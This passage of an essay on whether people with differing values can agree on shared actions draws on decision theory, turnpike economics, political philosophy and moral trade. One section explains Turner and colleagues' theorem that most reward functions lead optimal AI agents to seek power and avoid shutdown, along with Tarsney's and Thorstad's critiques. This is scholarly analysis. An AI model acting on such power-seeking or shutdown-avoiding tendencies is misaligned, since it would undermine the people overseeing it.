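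Kreps described one person with uncertain tastes, but we can also read each $s$ as a different person. Adding an item to a menu can't lower the score of anyone's best option. So if everyone will choose from the menu for themselves, nobody loses when it grows, whatever they turn out to want and however likely each taste is. Some people may gain nothing, so a larger menu isn't always a common improvement. The argument also works only if the larger menu contains everything on the smaller one, so it can't be used to compare a menu of fish and steak with one of three vegetable curries.

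Some people prefer a smaller menu of options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment. A dieter may choose a restaurant that serves no dessert. An altruist may not want Carlsmith's corrupting novel in the house, and a religious believer may not want the chance to reason their way out of their faith. People who fear what they might come to want have a reason to close options, and may disagree with people who trust their future selves. Gallow mentions more ordinary drawbacks of a longer menu. It takes longer to think about, and other people may resent someone who has more choices than they do.

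Most important decisions have uncertain results and lead to further decisions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) accounts for this by describing a person's position as the set of lotteries they can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, no one who maximises expected utility will prefer the other. They will strictly prefer the larger set if it also lets them take any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Everyone who cares which outcome happens can then improve on whatever lottery they would have picked from the smaller set, so they will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get the larger one.

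Free information never shrinks the set of outcomes a person can bring about, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Survival doesn't shrink the set either, if a living person can choose to do nothing and so produce exactly what would have followed their death. Money is a less certain case, because Tarsney thinks it takes quite a bit of idealisation to claim that money helps with any end. He also admits that most real choices close some possibilities and open others.

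People who all want power may want different kinds of it when neither set of options contains the other. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, there are ten possible outcomes, and a person is offered a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of their choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost gives one outcome of their choice a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

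| | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

People who are easy to please mainly want to avoid the worst outcome, so they choose a veto over one outcome, while people who are hard to please choose a boost to the chances of the one outcome they care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these two groups easygoing and fussy, and the division between them doesn't depend on which outcomes they like. Tarsney proves that no single ranking of positions by power can compare every pair and still predict which of the two a person with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

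### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out how many goals would favour each option in a standard model of decisions over time. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their designers rewarded them for.

Suppose an agent can go left into room A, or right into a hall that leads to rooms B and C. It stays for good in whichever room it enters. The rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the hall is worth nothing. Room A is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so going left is better in two orders and going right is better in four.

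The theorem extends this count to much more complicated environments, under several assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- Each state carries a fixed reward. The agent adds up its rewards over time, perhaps giving less weight to later ones.
- The agent acts optimally, so the theorem doesn't directly cover one that makes mistakes or has learned only a rough strategy.
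- The options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other. In the example, swapping the names of A and B turns the single option on the left into one of the two on the right. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states on either side.
- "Most" refers to rearrangements of rewards. One takes any reward function, moves its numbers around among the states in every possible way, and counts how many arrangements favour each action.

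The proof takes each arrangement that makes going left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the matching states, which makes going right strictly better. Each arrangement that favours going left therefore has its own partner that favours going right, so at least as many arrangements favour going right as going left. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For these agents, only where they can end up matters, and many more environments have the required symmetry. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

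The word "most" is a serious limitation when the question is whether everyone can agree. In the three-room example, a third of the orders still favour going left. With a thousand rooms on the right instead of two, one order in 1,001 would favour going left. If eight billion people held values in those proportions, about eight million would object to going right.

Rearranged rewards also probably reveal little about real values. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. If he is right, the proportion of arrangements that favour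 an action is a poor guide to the proportion of people who favour it. Human values come from a shared psychology and history, so people might agree much more than the count suggests, or nearly all might prefer the option with fewer rooms.

Thorstad also objects that the result depends on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner's environment with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. But a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, which would make Dreamland hardly better than being shut down. More options help people agree when the options differ in ways people care about.

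Gallow reaches a related result by a different route. He treats an agent's desires as a random draw, in which no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them. In one of his examples, the agent sees a different prize each day and can take it or wait, and taking a prize ends the game. With ten prizes, nine agents in ten should wait on the first day, because the first prize is the favourite of only one in ten. The agents agree less as the choices run out. By the ninth day only two prizes remain, and an agent that wants one of those two is as likely to take the ninth prize as to wait for the tenth. An agent is also as likely to prefer taking the third prize as taking the eighth, and the same is true of any two complete plans. Most agents agree on the first day only because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

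Gallow doesn't find a similar bias towards survival or gathering resources. Random desires can favour playing Russian roulette, because an agent that survives a round gets to decide whether to play again, while one that declines to play has no more decisions to make. Tarsney finds more support for survival, partly because he assumes that a living agent can reproduce whatever would have followed its death. Gallow allows agents to care about how an outcome came about, so they can value being alive and doing nothing differently from being dead. People do care about how outcomes come about, which is a reason to expect exceptions to any claim that everyone wants more options.

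### Routes that part late

In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered an economy that starts with one mix of machines, buildings and other capital and has to reach a different mix by a certain date. One particular mix allows everything to grow together at the fastest rate. If the date is far enough away, the most efficient plan moves the economy close to that mix, lets it grow there for most of the time, and turns towards the required mix near the end. They compared this to a driver who goes out of her way to use a turnpike, or toll motorway, because it is the fastest way to cover a long distance. Two planners with different targets would therefore follow much the same plan for most of the time.

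Economists later proved several kinds of turnpike theorem, which Lionel McKenzie surveyed in *Turnpike Theory* (1976). The kind most relevant to first steps concerns plans that start with the same stocks of capital but end with different ones. Under suitable conditions, the best plans stay close together early on if the end is distant enough.

A planning horizon is a length of time beyond which looking further ahead would not change what a planner should do first. In *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* (1984), James Bean and Robert Smith showed, roughly, that one exists if distant costs count for little enough today and the problem has a single best plan when it runs forever. If two different first decisions were tied, a small difference in the very distant future could decide between them, and no horizon would be long enough. Someone who cares as much about a lasting state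 in a million years as about tomorrow can't rely on this result, because it requires the distant future to count for little.

Distant goals can lose their influence on the first step even without discounting, as a simple example shows. Two travellers set out from a town at position 0. One has to be at +100 after $T$ steps and the other at −100. Each step costs the square of the distance moved. The only good inns are in the town, so each stop along the way also costs the square of its distance from 0. A traveller with destination $z$ therefore chooses positions $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{T-1}$ to minimise

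$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - x_{t-1})^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} x_t^2, \qquad x_0 = 0, \quad x_T = z.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $x_t$ to zero gives $x_{t+1} = 3x_t - x_{t-1}$. Every second Fibonacci number follows this rule (0, 1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on), so the best route is

$$x_t = z\, \frac{F(2t)}{F(2T)},$$

where $F(n)$ is the $n$th Fibonacci number, starting with $F(1) = F(2) = 1$. With five steps, the northbound traveller stops at about 1.8, 5.5, 14.5 and 38.2 before reaching 100. The southbound traveller does the same in the opposite direction.

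Without the cost of stopping away from town, each traveller would divide the journey into equal steps. The table compares the two cases and gives the percentage increase in a traveller's total cost if they stayed in town for the first step and then took the best route from there.

| Steps | First moves, with the cost of stops | Extra cost of staying put | First moves, without it | Extra cost of staying put |
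|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±33.3 | 50% | ±50 | 100% |
| 5 | ±1.8 | 0.14% | ±20 | 25% |
| 10 | ±0.015 | under 0.0001% | ±10 | 11% |

When the travellers have ten steps to go and share an interest in the inns, their first moves are almost identical, and either could agree to stay put and lose almost nothing. If the first move had to be a whole number, staying put would be best for both on any journey of seven steps or more. Without the inns, that would take more than 200 steps. Adding steps without the inns makes the first moves smaller only because it divides the same journey into more pieces, and the travellers still set off in opposite directions at once.

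The strength of the shared interest matters too. If stops cost only a hundredth as much, the first moves with ten steps to go are ±8.5, nearly the same as with no shared interest. The travellers would need about 50 steps to bring their first moves down to ±0.14. A weak shared interest can still lead them to nearly the same first move, but only when their destinations are many more steps away.

The travellers must also want the same thing from the journey, not just care about it. Suppose the northbound traveller's favourite inn is at +10 and the southbound traveller's is at −10, and each does worse the farther they are from their own favourite. As the journey gets longer, their first moves approach +6.2 and −6.2, and never get closer together than that. Delay makes their destinations irrelevant to the first step, but they still disagree about where to be in the meantime. People who disagree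 about how to live now, as well as about the final state of the world, might be in this position.

Another reason the travellers can agree is that they can turn back. With ten steps to go, a first move of 1 in the wrong direction adds only about 2.7 to a total cost of 6,180. But if a first step south permanently locked a gate on the northern road, the northbound traveller could never reach +100, and would object to that step as strongly with a thousand steps to go as with ten.

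The inequality $c > \Delta \times g$ from the epidemic example applies here too. If a first step leaves everyone just as able to reach their own ends, the loss of later chances, $\Delta$, is zero. Even a small shared interest in the meantime is then enough for agreement, however large the gap $g$ between their ends. A step that closes off some of those ends makes $\Delta$ large, and postponing the choice between them does not reduce it.

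### Separate futures

Each traveller controls every step of their own route and can reach their destination without stopping the other from reaching theirs. Similarly, Kreps's diner makes their own choice from the menu, and Turner's agent carries out its own best plan to the end. Because these results compare people who each control their own future, each $Q_i$ uses a different $\pi$, and the comparison tends to overstate agreement. In a shared world, people can come into conflict over who will make the later choices long before those choices arrive.

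Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will tend to take it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then guarantee an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Two people may both want money and influence, but each wants them for themselves.

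People who must share a future can even prefer a smaller menu of options to a larger one. Suppose a menu for two people contains only a compromise that each values at 60. A larger menu keeps the compromise and adds each person's favourite, which is worth 100 to that person and nothing to the other. A coin toss will decide who picks for both. The winner will pick their own favourite, so before the toss the larger menu is worth 50 on average to each person, and both prefer the smaller one.

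## Agreement through different reasons, shared procedures and trade

People who know they want different things from a shared future can still look for an action to agree on. They can settle what to do without discussing their reasons, adopt a method of deciding before anyone knows its result, or trade, with each giving up something minor for something that matters more to them.

### Leaving the reasons out

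Suppose three legislators vote to protect a rare beetle. One thinks humans have duties to other species, one thinks the beetle helps keep a forest stable, and one hopes it will yield a medicine. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) uses endangered species to illustrate what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In such an agreement, people accept the same result, and usually a modest reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory that would justify it. Some may not have a theory at all.

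Sunstein also uses "incompletely theorized agreements" for agreements on a general principle that leave its application open. For example, most people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" are crucial when divided people write a constitution. But people who agree only on a phrase still have to decide what to do, and the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) warns that such phrases can conceal large disagreements about particular cases.

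In the 1980s, the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to agree on guidelines for federal judges. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The members gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had passed before. As Sunstein admits, their agreement may have preserved whatever ignorance or prejudice had shaped those earlier sentences.

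In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens endorse the same principles of justice for moral reasons that each finds in their own outlook. He contrasted this with a truce, or modus vivendi. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, toleration would end once one side became strong enough.

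A small model makes the difference exact. Suppose the Agrarians and the Urbanists have agreed to leave each other's settlements alone, and the Agrarians value this peace at 60. If they attack, they win with probability $p$. Winning is worth 100 to them, losing is worth nothing, and the war costs them 10 either way. They may also think it wrong to drive people out of their homes, and $m$ is the weight they give to that. They keep the peace as long as

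$$60 > 100p - 10 - m.$$

If $m$ is zero, they attack once their chance of winning, $p$, rises above 70%. If $m$ is more than 30, they keep the peace even when they are certain to win. A truce depends on $p$, which changes with every shift in power, while an overlapping consensus depends on $m$.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) mentions a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism, and says Rawls would call their alliance a modus vivendi. It seems more stable than that, because neither supports vegetarianism out of fear of the other. Each would keep campaigning even if the other became powerful. But they agree about one policy, whereas Rawls wanted citizens to agree about the basic principles of their society.

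### Human rights and medical research

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what such rights are based on. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to their replies. He recalled a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain was certain that his own justification was the only sound one, but this did not stop him from agreeing on the list with people who were equally certain of theirs.

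The delegates who negotiated the text sometimes reached agreement by removing a justification. A draft of the first article said that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted it to mention God. The final version says that people are endowed with reason and conscience, but not who or what endowed them.

In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was building apartheid. Leaving out the reasons for the rights didn't secure agreement where a right conflicted with what a government wanted to do. The declaration had no legal force, and governments didn't agree on binding treaties until 1966, when they put civil and political rights in one and economic and social rights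 in another.

The second case is the National Commission that the US Congress created in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Congress acted after newspapers revealed that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission's 11 members differed in religion and came from medicine, psychology, law, ethics and other fields. Albert Jonsen was one of them, and Stephen Toulmin worked for the commission as a philosopher. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recall that the members usually agreed about which kinds of experiment were acceptable but gave different and sometimes incompatible principles to explain why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were surer of their judgements about cases than of the principles meant to support them.

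Jonsen and Toulmin were defending the method of reasoning from cases, so they had a stake in this account. The members also didn't agree on every case, and one of them, the law professor David Louisell, dissented from part of the commission's 1975 report on research on fetuses. The commission later agreed on three principles, which it published in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. People can accept principles this broad and still disagree about what they require, so the members may have agreed on them the way people agree on freedom of speech.

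### Whether such agreements last

People who agree for different reasons may disagree about the next case. If chemists find that the beetle contains nothing useful, the legislator who hoped for a medicine no longer has a reason to protect it, and the other two may be surprised to lose an ally. Critics therefore consider these agreements shallow and unstable.

Support can also last longer when people have separate reasons for it, depending on how many supporters an action needs. Suppose each legislator's reason independently has a 20% chance of failing over the next ten years, while three other legislators share a single reason with the same chance of failing.

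| Still in favour after ten years | One shared reason | Three separate reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 80% | 51% |
| At least two | 80% | 90% |
| At least one | 80% | 99% |

When people support the beetle's protection for separate reasons, a majority is more likely to go on supporting it, which helps preserve a law, but it is much less likely that everyone will, which weakens a pact that any member can end.

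Sunstein gives the critics a different reply, arguing that if judges had once settled on a complete theory of equality, the law might have stopped developing. Because they decided narrower questions, later judges could ask whether discrimination by sex or disability was like discrimination by race. People who lose a case on narrow grounds also lose much less, since the court has not rejected their whole outlook and they may win next time. Sunstein still thinks people should use deeper arguments to challenge a commitment that rests on a clear mistake or denies some people's basic dignity.

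Judges also avoid theory because they are busy. Extrapolated people have all the time they need, so some present agreements might not survive extrapolation. More thought won't divide legislators whose fully worked-out theories all protect the beetle, but it might divide them if they agree only because none of them has worked out what their theory implies. Agreement between people who have already examined their reasons is therefore better evidence of what their extrapolated selves would agree on.

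### Joint policies on AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy researchers. Some worried mainly about harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and others mainly about what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups suspend their dispute and support the same policies if nobody expects to resolve the dispute soon and they share an urgent practical problem.

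They suggested four areas where this might work: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, and restrictions on tools that governments and companies can use to steer people's beliefs without their knowledge. A researcher might support the last of these because of surveillance today, or because one generation might someday use such tools to fix its values in place for all later ones.

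Stix and Maas looked to earlier technologies for evidence that unity helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed defences against ballistic missiles. They kept to concrete goals they agreed on, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003, which may have weakened their influence on policy. These few cases suggest that agreement can be useful, but they don't show how often people with different aims can reach it.

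Stix and Maas also describe how such an agreement could go wrong. The parties may not know which future question will divide them. If they settle quickly on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led them both to prefer a different one. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which would stop people from discussing their differences but give no guidance on what to do.

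Two joint calls in 2025 brought together people who disagree about much else. In October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They all preferred waiting to building superintelligence now, but a person could sign because of any one of the worries in the statement's preamble, which ranged from lost jobs and liberties to human extinction. The statement didn't specify how much consensus or support would be enough, so the signatories could disagree about whether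 the conditions had been met once someone claimed they had.

A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. It offered examples but left governments to choose the list. Signing a public letter requires very little sacrifice, so both calls are weaker evidence of agreement than a law or treaty that required its supporters to give something up.

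### Agreeing on a method

Arbital gives the example of two physicists who have to tell an AI the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is $9.1 \times 10^{-28}$ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither wants to program in the other's figure, and both would think a compromise figure was wrong. But they can agree to give the AI good rules for weighing evidence and let it work out the answer.

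Arbital presents CEV as an agreement of this kind. Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated values to differ, but while nobody has worked out what those values are, Alice will struggle to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that an AI should follow hers rather than Bob's. Extrapolating everyone's values is therefore the obvious thing to agree on. Arbital suggests they could also set up checks now, in case Dennis and Evelyn later build the AI and are tempted to change the plan.

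The two cases differ because both physicists want the AI to have the true figure, so the one who turns out to be wrong learns something and loses nothing, whereas Alice loses something if she learns that an AI will follow values she doesn't share. Arbital accepts that people probably don't all have the same moral questions in mind. For people who don't, agreeing on the method is partly a gamble, and those who lose may want to withdraw once they know the result.

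Suppose the Agrarians and the Urbanists ask a commission to work out which society people would want after long reflection, and promise to build it. As before, each group values its own society at 100 and the other at 20. If they don't make the promise, they will fight, which is worth 40 to each. While both results seem equally likely, the promise is worth an average of 60 to each group, so both make it. Then the commission chooses the Urbanists' society. The Agrarians now expect 20 if they keep the promise and 40 if they fight, so they will break it unless they would face a penalty of more than 20. Their values haven't changed, but they agreed because they didn't yet know the result.

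The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the same problem in 1971. Homeowners can insure one another against fire while nobody knows whose house will burn, but once everyone knows, those whose houses are safe have no reason to join. Information that is useful to each person can therefore leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have made a binding agreement.

People may also accept a method because each side overestimates its chances. Suppose the alternative to the promise is a lasting mixture of villages and cities, which both groups value at 65. At even odds the promise is worth only 60 to each group, so both would refuse it. But if each group is 70% sure that careful reflection will vindicate its own side, each values the promise at $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 = 76$, and both accept. The two forecasts can't both be right. Whatever the true odds, the promise is worth a total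 of 120 to the two groups and the mixture is worth 130, so at least one group would do better to refuse. This spurious unanimity would disappear if the groups compared their forecasts and agreed on one.

Someone might even reject the result of extrapolating their own values. In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after ages of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's. That person would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that explaining the result would always help, and compare it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Yudkowsky calls this problem distance. Someone may agree to follow their extrapolated values before knowing what they are, then find them too alien to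 accept.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposed a shared procedure for humanity called the long reflection. Once humanity was safe from catastrophe, it would spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. People with very different values might support this, since each would keep the chance to persuade the others.

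The economist Robin Hanson objected in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Many small choices about work, families and technology add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control over the world than any government has had. In the terms of the epidemic example, handing over that much control could lower a group's later chance of getting its way by a large $\Delta$, and the group might refuse for that reason alone.

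Like other proposals to wait, the long reflection appeals less to people who are already certain of their values. A person who thinks that farming animals is an atrocity may not want to wait centuries for everyone else to finish thinking. MacAskill himself doubts that anything like the long reflection will happen, and treats it as an ideal to approximate. Smaller versions seem easier to agree on. People could postpone one irreversible decision, such as who may claim land beyond Earth, while ordinary life continued to change.

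### Trading across moral views

People with different values can trade without sharing a reason or waiting for a result. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. A colleague points out that their donations will cancel out. They both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

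Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each value a dollar for their own campaign at 1, a dollar for the other's campaign at −1, and a dollar for Oxfam at 0.4. The table shows what each combination is worth to Rebecca. Christopher's values are the same with the two campaigns swapped.

| | Christopher funds his campaign | Christopher gives to Oxfam |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca funds her campaign | 0 | 1,400 |
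| Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −600 | 800 |

The deal is a common improvement because it gives them 800 each where they would otherwise have had nothing, although each would most like to fund their own campaign while the other gave to Oxfam. They still disagree about guns as much as before. They only need some other cause that they both value, so the trade would fail between two people who were opposed on everything.

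The deal can survive some disagreement about the facts as well. Suppose each of them thinks their own campaign uses money $k$ times as effectively as the other one does. Without a deal, each then expects the two donations to have the same effect as $1000(1 - 1/k)$ dollars for their own campaign. If $w$ is the value of a dollar to Oxfam, the deal gives them $2000w$, so both accept it if

$$w > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

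If they each think their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's ($k = 2$), Oxfam has to be at least a quarter as good a use of money as their own campaign, which is the threshold Ord gives. The threshold never rises above a half, however large $k$ becomes.

The table also shows why Rebecca and Christopher have to trust each other. Whatever Christopher does, Rebecca gains 600 by secretly funding her campaign. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ord suggests remedies such as checking receipts, repeating the deal every year so that cheating ends a profitable arrangement, or leaving a deposit that a cheat would lose.

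The parties have a harder time being sure what would have happened without the deal. In another of Ord's examples, Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. People might also behave worse so that others will offer them something to stop. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would make an offer. Ord thinks this could use up much of the gain from moral trade, but that people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good.

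Some trades need a coin toss. Suppose two people each have a project, and they can work separately or together on one of the two. Each values working separately at 10, joint work on their own project at 25, and joint work on the other's at 8. Neither will agree to join the other's project, because 8 is less than 10. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each expects $0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 8 = 16.5$, and both prefer that to working alone. But like the groups that promised to follow the commission, the loser of the toss will be tempted to break the agreement and go back to working alone.

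Moral trade is still rare. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped American voters in different states swap votes, so that a minor candidate's supporter in a close state could vote for a major candidate in exchange for a vote for the minor one in a safe state. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord shows that both sides could gain from such deals, but nobody has yet shown that many people would make them.

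### Dividing a much larger future

Moral trade could matter far more if people were dividing the resources of many galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority who would be almost completely satisfied with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, and a minority who want to fill as much space as possible with happiness. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would then get nearly everything they want, even though each would think it a poor use of the universe to devote all of it to the other's ideal.

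The division works because one group's wants are easy to satisfy. If both groups thought that twice the resources would always be twice as good, one group would lose the same amount with each galaxy the other gained. An even split would give each group half of what it could have had, and no other division would be better for both.

Groups with different values might still gain by using the same resources for two purposes, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. Splitting the resources equally gives each group 50% of what it could have achieved with all of them. If they built a shared society of blissful and wise people, each might get 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would often be possible between groups that both want ever more resources, because the best way to produce one very particular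 good is unlikely to produce much of another. Groups whose values look similar may also have less to gain from trade than groups whose values don't. Two people who want everyone to worship, but disagree about which god, may find no compromise. Either could make a deal with an environmentalist who doesn't mind which god people worship.

Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he gives in, he loses resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his values than it would be without her. Even rare threats could be disastrous when causing harm takes fewer resources than doing good. If a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does a hundred times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would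 cancel out all the good done with the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Laws can also prevent trades that would have done no harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that a majority might ban whatever a minority values most. It compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which might seem to someone who values only pleasure to be bans on the best things money can buy. (What happens when a bargain fails, and what each side can expect if it does, also affects the terms that the parties accept.)

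Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the same bargaining procedure could produce very different results at different times. People who mainly want ordinary comforts can be satisfied with few resources today. Once they are rich enough to have every comfort, their remaining wants may grow with the resources available, and satisfying them would take far more. This favours bargaining early, whereas under the long reflection people would put off their largest decisions.

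### Living together without shared values

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that people don't need their values to converge, even after ideal reflection. It develops a framework from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo and others, 2024). The paper compares a society to a patchwork quilt. The communities keep different values, and conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch them together. For example, strangers can drive safely through a city by following the same traffic laws, without agreeing on where anyone should be going.

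Leibo and colleagues contrast this with what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same beliefs, values or plans. They count CEV among the ideas that rest on this assumption, but CEV requires less agreement than that. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, so people would need to agree on some things, such as not being turned into paperclips, but not on everything. Leibo and colleagues are right, though, that CEV gives idealised wishes authority over people's actual ones, and that a community that rejects the idealisation may see the result as coercion.

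Leibo and colleagues also deny that people must converge even on facts, because communities differ over what counts as evidence. One may trust experiments, while another trusts sacred texts or the judgement of elders. This would be a serious problem for the two physicists, who can leave the electron's mass to a method only because they both accept it. It would also undermine the assumption that extrapolated people share one set of probabilities $P$. But a shared method can settle some disputes between people who disagree about much else. Pilots from very different cultures rely on the same altimeters, and Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

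They apply their view to preventing human extinction, where agreement looks easiest. Nearly everyone may support that as a slogan. A concrete plan has to specify which sacrifices are acceptable, who will make them and which parts of human life must be preserved, and people's values differ on all three. Some cultures rank sacred values above survival. Even people who accept a plan may hold back until others join, or leave the sacrifices to others once it has started, so a change can be an improvement for everyone without anyone acting on it.

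Leibo and colleagues describe something weaker than agreement on action. They point out that people follow rules because they respect the process that produced them, because they benefit, out of habit, or because the state forces them to. When the US government enforced the desegregation of schools, many white parents complied with a rule they would have abolished if they could. Their compliance let people live under the same law, but it wasn't a common improvement by their values.

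Most arrangements for living with disagreement are also easy to reverse. If a court rules that a religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, the losing side can bring another case, elect different legislators or buy its cakes elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues want many centres of authority, so that no community can dominate the rest and disputes can stay open. People can put up with losing for now if they expect to return to the question, but they have much less reason to do so if the decision will be permanent.

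## When disagreement about the far future reaches the present

Two groups with different moral views may share many priorities before they reach the point, described in Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on convergence, where one group's near-best future rules out the other's. If that point is far off, they might work on the shared priorities together and leave the disagreement for later. But they can foresee the conflict, and they may ask how each priority will affect who gets to decide the outcome. Curing a disease may make little difference to that. A project that makes one group larger, richer or better armed can start the argument early, even though both groups still think the project is good in itself.

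### How small a shift is too much

Suppose the Agrarians and the Urbanists can build a railway together. Both want faster travel and cheaper goods, but the railway would draw people into the towns along its route and make it a little more likely that the country ends up as cities for good. Let $G$ be the value of the railway's ordinary benefits to the Agrarians, $L$ the loss they would suffer if the country became cities instead of villages, and $\Delta$ the amount the railway adds to the chance of cities. They agree to build it only if

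$$G > \Delta L.$$

This is the condition from the epidemic example, with $G$ in place of $c$ and $L$ in place of $g$. If $G = 1$ and $L = 100$, the Agrarians will accept the railway only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of cities. The limit is the same whether they expect to win or lose the later contest, because only the change in that chance matters.

The size of $L$ depends on how long the result would last. Suppose the Agrarians lose 1 unit each year that the country is one of cities, and each year there is a fixed chance that it goes back to villages for good.

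| Yearly chance of going back | Expected loss $L$ | $\Delta$ must stay below, if $G = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points |

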